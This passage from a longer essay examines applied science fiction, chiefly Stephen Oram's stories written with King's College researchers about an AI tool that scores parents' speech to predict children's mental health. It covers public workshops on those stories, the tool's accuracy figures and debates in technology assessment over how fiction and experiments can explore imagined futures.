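In the King's project, one author had a great deal of material, but Aicardi and Oram have also worked with several authors. In 2018 Aicardi ran "Transforming Future Science through Science Fiction" with Oram and Virtual Futures, and the Cultural Institute at King's and the Human Brain Project supported it. Virtual Futures' *Science Meets Science Fiction* (2018) names the authors as Oram, Pippa Goldschmidt and Geoff Ryman, who had previously commissioned an anthology of collaborations between scientists and writers. They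 worked with scientists at King's to turn current research into short stories, so the experts were involved before the writing began. The organisers wanted to help scientists explain their research to the public and to make them reflect on it themselves. The project led to readings and a panel discussion at a London bookshop that June.

Aicardi and colleagues say that each author digests the material differently, which produces a greater variety of futures. Using several authors also makes it easier to see where an idea came from. If three writers receive the same briefing and only one invents a corrupt employer, the idea probably came more from the writer than from the briefing. If all three do, the briefing may contain something that deserves attention, although the writers may also have been influenced by the same novels.

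Oram has edited two larger collections with Benjamin Greenaway for Cybersalon, a digital think tank founded in 1997. The first, *22 Ideas About the Future* (2022), came out of a year of events and workshops on money, communities and identity, health and food, and shopping. Its contributors include a poet, a mathematician, a consultant to humanitarian organisations and a man who plans train schedules. Some, such as Cybersalon's chair, Eva Pascoe, are both technologists and authors. Experts and writers worked together on the book, which combines fiction with factual commentary. Cybersalon gives no timetable for the collaboration.

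Speed may have weakened some of the stories. Oram's *Extracting Humanity* reprints four stories from *22 Ideas*. Allen Ashley, a fellow science fiction writer, praised the collection overall in Vector's *Applied Science Fiction* but found a couple of pieces weaker than the rest. He thought this might be because the four reprinted stories were written quickly or under very tight guidelines.

The timetable is much clearer for the second anthology, *All Tomorrow's Futures* (2024). According to Cybersalon's *Announcing New Anthology “All Tomorrow’s Futures”*, the experts gave writers a briefing and reading material, and the writers took three weeks to form an idea, discussed it with the experts in a video call and then had four weeks to write. The stories were to be about 2,500 words long, or roughly seventeen minutes read aloud, and set in the 2050s. A barrister and an official from the College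 of Policing led the workshop on policing. Their theme came with questions for the writers, including whether algorithms might reward good behaviour and automatically punish bad.

Elizabeth Black, an AI researcher at King's, worked with five writers on the future of education. She helped them develop their stories in workshops and then wrote a response to the finished work, according to King's College London's *King's academics look into crystal ball in new future gazing sci-fi anthology* (2024). Oram's story in the anthology follows Simone, a rebellious student facing exams when everyone has an AI assistant in their pocket, according to Cybersalon's *“All Tomorrow's Futures” book launch at EasterCon*.

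Black joined before the stories were written, when an expert can still prevent mistakes, and commented on them afterwards, where readers could see any disagreement. Her early involvement probably made the stories more accurate, but it also made her a less independent critic, because she had helped to shape the ideas.

Oram thinks such projects work only if everyone takes part as an equal. In his *Vector* editorial, he suggests paying everyone equally, but notes that experts often do this work as part of a salaried job. He therefore prefers introductions and activities that show that writers and members of the public bring expertise too.

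The stories he wrote with TwinsUK involved far fewer people. For "Zygosity Saves the Day", he visited the twin study, talked to its researchers and spent time with a pair of twins who were joining it. The story is about being a twin and about different ways of providing healthcare. "My Vagus Proxy" began with his own idea about the gut and mental health. He emailed a short outline to Claire Steves, who heads TwinsUK, and asked, "is any of this possible?" A long meeting over coffee followed, then many emails as he wrote.

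The plot required people's gut microbes to affect them quickly. In King's College London's *In conversation with Stephen Oram and Professor Claire Steves*, Steves says major changes usually take time, but emerging research suggests some short-term effects are possible. Oram used those ideas in the story. This is an efficient way to get the science right, but a writer who asks one expert whether something is possible is likely to learn only the part of the science that suits the plot. Steves treats patients, but neither she nor Oram mentions any workshop like those for the speech tool, where other people could have asked what else might happen.

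Aicardi and Oram now also teach their approach. Ticket Tailor's *Applied science fiction for participatory futures* (2026) advertised a three-hour workshop at King's in June 2026, where participants would start from a real scientific project and leave with the beginnings of a story.

### Whether working with scientists tames the writer

A writer who depends on scientists for material, access and sometimes a fee may be less critical of them, or may promote their project without meaning to. Oram told TwinsUK that he had learned not to worry about scientists constraining his imagination, because many had sparked parts of stories that he "wouldn't have arrived at on my own". One example is the scientist's remark behind "Standard Deviations". But this answers only part of the objection, since a writer can get new ideas from scientists and still avoid any that would embarrass them.

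The rule against very dark stories gives the objection some support. Aicardi and colleagues say that they adopted it partly to keep scientists willing to appear with the author. The scientists can therefore affect the tone without asking for any changes, and Oram's control over the text does not prevent this, because he accepts the rule before he starts writing. A story in which social workers take a child from her mother because of a wrong score would probably break the rule, even if everyone on the team thought it could happen.

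The compromise is defensible because the researchers are best placed to change the tool, and a story will not influence them if they refuse to discuss it. The rule also excludes very rosy stories, which would make better advertisements, and it left room for criticism. Ashley, who calls Oram a great friend, read "Standard Deviations" as a warning that predictions about mental health could limit a person's choices and liberty.

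Some scientists can evidently cope with much darker material. Gabrielle Samuel, who studies environmental justice and health at King's, wrote a commentary on dystopian stories for *All Tomorrow's Futures*. In one, an AI governs a London that is short of food and electricity. In another, the very rich escape climate laws on a cruise liner. Samuel said she enjoyed the experience, though scientists presumably find a bleak story easier to enjoy when it isn't about their own invention.

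The starting point of the King's stories may have favoured the project more than the rule about tone did. Oram had asked the researchers to imagine a tool that succeeded by their own standards, and both stories are set in worlds that have adopted it. This is a good way to ask whether people should want the tool even if it works, but it is less likely to produce a story about a clinic that buys a tool that works badly, or about a health service that spends the money on therapists instead. The story about the clinic is quite plausible, since the team's prototype was not accurate enough for clinical use.

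"My Vagus Proxy" comes closer to promotion. In the story, an aid programme improves a community's gut health, and people become happier and take better care of one another and the planet. Oram entered it in a competition at the Dubai Future Forum, where it was a top-ten finalist. He hoped that people deciding where to invest would read it and think about poor diet and mental health, which is a public cause and not a product. But Steves says scientists worry about overselling what is possible, and an investor could easily take a hopeful story with a professor's name attached as a sign that the treatment works. An easy way to find out what the collaboration had left out would be to ask a second author with no ties to the researchers to write from the same outline, with no limit on how bleak the story could be.

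## What the readings and workshops showed

Oram and members of the scientific team presented the stories in June 2022 at Conway Hall in London. King's College London had advertised a free evening of readings and a panel discussion about how AI might predict children's mental health problems in ten to twenty years. A train strike kept many people away, and only about 15 came, but the scientists ended up glad of the small turnout. People asked follow-up questions and pressed for proper answers, and the panel found the conversation livelier than at large public events and less formal than on a patient advisory board. However, the people who came despite the strike were probably more interested in speech analysis than most.

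Oram then took one or both stories to other audiences on his own. On their project poster, Firth and colleagues count nine further events, including literature festivals and seminars. Aicardi and colleagues mention science fiction conventions, an online conference run by the Goethe Institute in Indonesia, and workshops on AI ethics with students and teachers at the University of Zurich. Some groups understood the mother in "A Mother's Nightmare", while others insisted that a good mother would never behave as she does. Aicardi and colleagues attribute this split to cultural differences over the role of mothers.

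The disagreement matters for the tool because the software learns from raters, and raters with different ideas of a good mother may also disagree about what a negative one sounds like. It also shows a risk of using fiction, since an audience can easily spend the evening judging a fictional woman and never discuss the software.

### What eighteen people said

The team held four workshops in 2023 and 2024. Participants read the stories together and then discussed them. Eight young carers, aged 13 to 19, came through Carers' Hub Lambeth, a south London organisation that supports young people looking after a relative or friend. Four teenagers with mental illness belonged to an advisory group at the Maudsley, a psychiatric research centre. Six parents of autistic children attended two workshops arranged with the charity Autistica. Some of these parents were autistic themselves.

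Parents and young people both doubted that a parent's account could be trusted, but for different reasons. According to Firth and colleagues, parents said that families facing years on a waiting list might describe a child inaccurately to "game the system" and get treatment sooner. The young people thought a parent might hold back for fear of being judged, might not know how the child felt, or might come from a family or culture where nobody discusses mental health. One participant added that a child can be silent at home but loud and disruptive at school. Better software would not solve these problems, because it would still be scoring a misleading account.

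Parents reacted strongly to the idea that a family might have to hand over personal data to get help. They wanted consent to be continuous, so people could reconsider it as circumstances changed. One parent worried that future AI could identify families from recordings that are anonymous today. The young people asked who would see their data and for how long. They also asked where the tool's training data came from and which coding language the team was using.

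Both groups feared that a prediction could be self-fulfilling. A child told at ten that she is likely to develop depression may see every bad week as the beginning of it. The young people added that parents might treat such a child differently.

Parents also questioned whether the tool addressed the right problem. They said that families needed timely access to expert clinicians and effective treatments, and that a quicker assessment would not provide either. They were also critical of clinicians, because different clinicians had told them very different things about their children.

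Even so, the participants were less hostile than Firth had expected. She told the National Children's Bureau that she had assumed most views would be negative. Parents suggested using AI to speed up the first stages of an assessment or pull together diagnostic information, although one said it should never be "more than a helper for grunt work". Many young people preferred a doctor but thought the tool would be better than nothing, and some suggested recording children as well as parents.

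### What changed in the researchers' thinking

Aicardi and colleagues say that these discussions strengthened the scientists' view that nobody should rush the tool's development and that it should stay within the National Health Service, without private interests from the technology industry. More unexpectedly, the scientists began to discuss whether anyone should predict children's mental health at all, with or without AI. A prediction prevents very little if the child then waits three years for treatment, although clinical researchers widely assume that prediction is the best form of prevention.

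Aicardi and colleagues see this as a step towards futures literacy, the ability to notice the assumptions behind one's picture of the future and to imagine other futures. The discussion about prediction is their best example, because the whole project depended on the assumption discussed. The other two examples are weaker because the scientists already held those views to some extent.

It is also hard to see what the team did differently as a result. In Inspire the Mind, Firth says the researchers will keep working on more accurate tools and try to prevent bias against poorer parents and those from racially minoritised backgrounds. They also want large studies of young people's mental health to measure expressed emotion. These plans are compatible with going slowly, but by working on a better scoring tool, the researchers still assume that somebody ought to use the scores.

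### How well the tool worked

The team tested its software on 240 recordings that trained researchers had already rated for negativity. It counted ratings of 0 and 1 as low and ratings of 2 to 5 as high. The models that combined a mother's words with the sound of her voice gave the most balanced results, and Firth and colleagues report these counts for the best of them:

| Trained raters' score | Software: low | Software: high | Total |
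|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 31 | 80 |
| High | 52 | 108 | 160 |

The software found 108 of the 160 high recordings, a sensitivity of 0.675. It correctly identified 49 of the 80 low recordings, a specificity of 0.613. Overall, it agreed with the raters on 157 of the 240 recordings, an accuracy of 0.654.

A program that labelled every recording "high" would score slightly better on accuracy, at 0.667, because two thirds of the recordings were high, but it would be useless because it would flag every family. One of the team's models, which used only the sound of the voice, came close to doing this. Its accuracy was 0.717, but it wrongly flagged about 61 of the 80 low recordings. The combined model is less accurate but much better at recognising low recordings, so accuracy alone is a poor guide here.

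The "low" results are the most worrying. The combined model labelled 101 recordings low, but the raters had scored 52 of those as high, so a clinician who was reassured by a low result would be wrong slightly more often than right. In a clinic where fewer parents scored high, low results would be more reliable and high results less reliable.

Firth puts the usual standard for such tools at about 70% accuracy and says this one needs more work before anyone uses it in health appointments. The recordings were on cassettes about twenty years old, so newer audio might give better results.

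All these errors concern the scoring of speech. When the software "missed" a recording, it disagreed with a trained rater about how negative a mother sounded, and her child may still have grown up well. Heidi Christensen's project plan treated the link with children's later mental health as a separate question, to be tested after allowing for the problems a child already had at five and for mental illness in the family. The workshop participants also doubted the human ratings, so most of their objections would remain even if the software matched the raters every time.

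### What the workshops can establish

Firth and colleagues call storytelling "a productive method" of involving the public. They also conclude from the detail of the comments that factual or technical descriptions are not the only information that helps people understand a technology. This modest claim is probably true, but the workshops cannot show that stories work better than a plain description, because no group received only a description.

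A description might have produced many of the same comments. Parents who have spent years trying to get an assessment don't need fiction to think of waiting lists. Firth and colleagues mention a public dialogue, run by the polling company Ipsos for the health service's AI laboratory, in which people also suggested uses for AI in healthcare without the help of Oram's stories.

The evidence also comes entirely from people who worked on the project, including Oram, who co-wrote both papers about the workshops. The team ran the sessions as patient and public involvement, which needed no ethical approval, and produced no dataset for anyone else to analyse. That is normal for this kind of work, but outsiders have to rely on the team's summary of what people said and on its judgement that the stories prompted them to say it.

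Eighteen people are too few to show how common an opinion is, and these eighteen were unusual. All six parents had autistic children, which probably explains why they worried about bias against neurodivergent parents, who may express affection differently. Six other parents might never have mentioned it. But one person can be enough to identify a possible problem, so the workshops are useful as a source of things to check, such as whether the software scores autistic parents too harshly. They don't show which of these things the team should check first.

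They also provide some evidence that fiction has an advantage over a factsheet. Aicardi and colleagues report that some participants seemed more willing to describe their own experience after talking about the characters. Others could discuss a painful subject through the characters without talking about their own lives. This is only an impression, but it is plausible, especially for a teenager who looks after an ill parent and has just met seven other people in the same position.

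Aicardi and colleagues see later readings as a way to reach groups they had struggled to involve earlier. But the young carers and the parents came to the stories after Oram had chosen the situations. Young carers might have asked for a different story, perhaps one about a boy whose mother is too ill to talk about him for five minutes.

### The sceptical account

Walton and Levontin consider a harsher view, that writers have an interest in promoting the power of writing. This would explain why comparisons are so rare in applied science fiction, since it is less clear who would benefit from checking. They also ask how many organisations have been pleased enough with the results to continue for years with a changing group of writers.

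The people who run these projects examine their own work. In *From Sociotechnical Foresight to Applied Science Fiction*, a 2026 conference abstract, Aicardi and Mahfoud promise to analyse the "value, limitations, and constraints" of their experiments, and call the question of who gets heard "crucial and uneasy". But Walton and Levontin's point is about incentives, so answering it would take someone with no stake in the answer.

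They reply to the sceptic that science fiction clearly has some influence, through public debate, people's values and the funding of science and defence. They suggest that it may make important differences that nobody can yet explain properly. This is a fair defence of science fiction in general, but it is less helpful to a laboratory deciding whether to commission two short stories. Even if a famous television series can inspire an engineer, a reading to fifteen people may not be worthwhile.

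Oram replies that experts often return to the projects he and Aicardi run, "so there must be some perceived value" in them. Claire Steves, for example, met Oram through "Strange Brains, Alien Minds", an earlier King's project led by Aicardi, and has worked with him on several projects since, according to TwinsUK. Busy scientists don't usually return to something they consider a waste of time, but they may return because they enjoy it. They are also returning to the same two people, while Walton and Levontin asked about organisations that continue with different writers.

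Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, founded in 2012, is closer to what they had in mind. It puts writers and artists into small teams with experts to produce books of stories, art and essays. *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment* (Eschrich, Finn and Wylie, 2026) describes books published between 2017 and 2025 with support from NASA, the National Science Foundation, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and the Department of Energy. Each funder appears only once, so the list isn't clear evidence of repeat funding, although the laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy. The centre has run other projects, and some funders may well have returned for those.

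Eschrich and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to assess whether their approach is effective, and they make no claims about its influence on readers or policy. They also say that their contributors tend to be better off than average and to come from universities and other high-status institutions. The centre has been doing this for fourteen years, which counters the claim that nobody continues with applied science fiction, but it does not answer the criticism that few people test it.

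### The debate in technology assessment

The Arizona paper and the one by Aicardi and colleagues both appeared in July 2026 in a special issue of *TATuP*, a journal of technology assessment. Science fiction is an awkward subject for a field that is supposed to give decision-makers reliable information. Mehnert, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds*, point out that technology assessors want scenarios to be plausible and easy to compare, while a science fiction writer builds one detailed world that need not be plausible. A health ministry could use scenarios for the speech tool to see what a change in privacy law would do, but it could not use Oram's stories this way, because they differ from one another in almost every respect.

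Mehnert and colleagues still see a use for fiction in exploring how a technology might fit into people's lives, but they are more wary of its effect on expectations. In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted the word "her" during a presentation of ChatGPT, linking it to a film about a fictional AI. A company can use a story to make its product seem desirable or inevitable, and Mehnert and colleagues warn that such stories can also hide bias by presenting algorithms as neutral. Oram's stories are much more ambivalent than an advertisement, but a reader who has spent ten minutes reading about the speech tool in a story may still find it easier to accept in a clinic.

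In the issue's editorial, Farooque, who also works at Arizona State, sets the debate in a history that begins with late nineteenth-century forecasters, who mixed science with fiction, mostly to entertain. Writers with scientific training, such as H. G. Wells, then used fiction for warning and propaganda, and nobody held them to account. A US government report of 1937 replaced speculative stories with systematic methods, but after the war forecasters relied so heavily on what they could calculate that they lost much of their imagination. Farooque wants fiction back as "disciplined imagination", combined with public participation, because experts can judge what is feasible but the public has to say what is just or intolerable.

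Farooque calls the goal "exploration with accountability" but does not explain who would hold a writer to account, or for what. The King's project provided some accountability, since scientists checked the stories for plausibility and the team passed the public's comments back to the researchers. But nobody outside the project checked whether the stories had steered the discussion.

Aicardi and colleagues see a different purpose for fiction. They follow the philosopher Armin Grunwald, who argues that a technology that exists only as a vision has no consequences to measure yet, so assessors should study the meanings people attach to it. The scientists saw the speech tool as relief for an overstretched service, while for the parents it could mean another way to blame them. If the aim is to bring out such differences, the workshops succeeded, and the size of the groups matters less than it would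 if someone used the findings to decide whether clinics should have the tool.

### Testing imagined futures by experiment

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose testing imagined futures by experiment. They start from the remark about the traffic jam that Oram likes, but they want to put people into a simulation of the jam and measure what they do. Researchers give participants different versions of a future technology and compare their choices. In studies of driverless cars that Rahwan and his colleagues began in 2016, people wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible in a crash when they answered as citizens, but preferred cars that protected the passengers when they answered as buyers. The studies showed that this conflict was widespread, which a novelist could not have done by imagining it.

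The method could test some of the worries raised in the workshops. To find out whether parents would change how they speak to get a high score, researchers could ask two groups of parents to talk about their children for five minutes and tell only one group to imagine that a high score would shorten the wait for treatment. If that group sounded more negative, the tool would have a problem that better speech recognition could not fix.

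Rahwan and colleagues identify three reasons why such a result might not hold in the future. People may be bad at imagining how they would behave, and a parent who pretends to be on a waiting list is not as desperate as one who is. The technology may turn out differently, as happened with surveys that asked people about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds. Society may also change, as it did when the pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. Realistic simulations, such as mock apps and virtual reality, help only with the first problem. Oram's stories have the same weaknesses, but they do not produce a percentage that a minister might quote. Rahwan and colleagues themselves warn against such false precision.

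They therefore recommend technologies that exist at least as a small prototype and have moderate effects that appear quickly enough to measure. The speech tool qualifies, but some of its most important possible effects do not. In "Standard Deviations", the trouble starts when a woman applies for a job years after the assessment, and a self-fulfilling prediction might take a whole childhood to come true. No laboratory can run an experiment that long on a technology nobody uses yet. On their project's website, *Science Fiction Science*, Rahwan and colleagues describe the method as a complement to science fiction and expert panels, and these slow effects are a good reason to keep using both.

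Eschrich and colleagues add that measurement can hide assumptions because it looks rigorous. In the waiting-list experiment, for instance, the researchers would have decided in advance that treatment was scarce and that a score should affect who got it. The parents at the Autistica workshops questioned that kind of premise, and an experiment that only recorded their voices would have missed their questions.

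An experiment could also make the comparison that the King's workshops lacked. Some groups would read Oram's stories and others would read a plain description of the tool. People who did not know what each group had read would then count the different concerns it raised. This would avoid most of the problems with studying the future, because it would measure how people respond to a story today.
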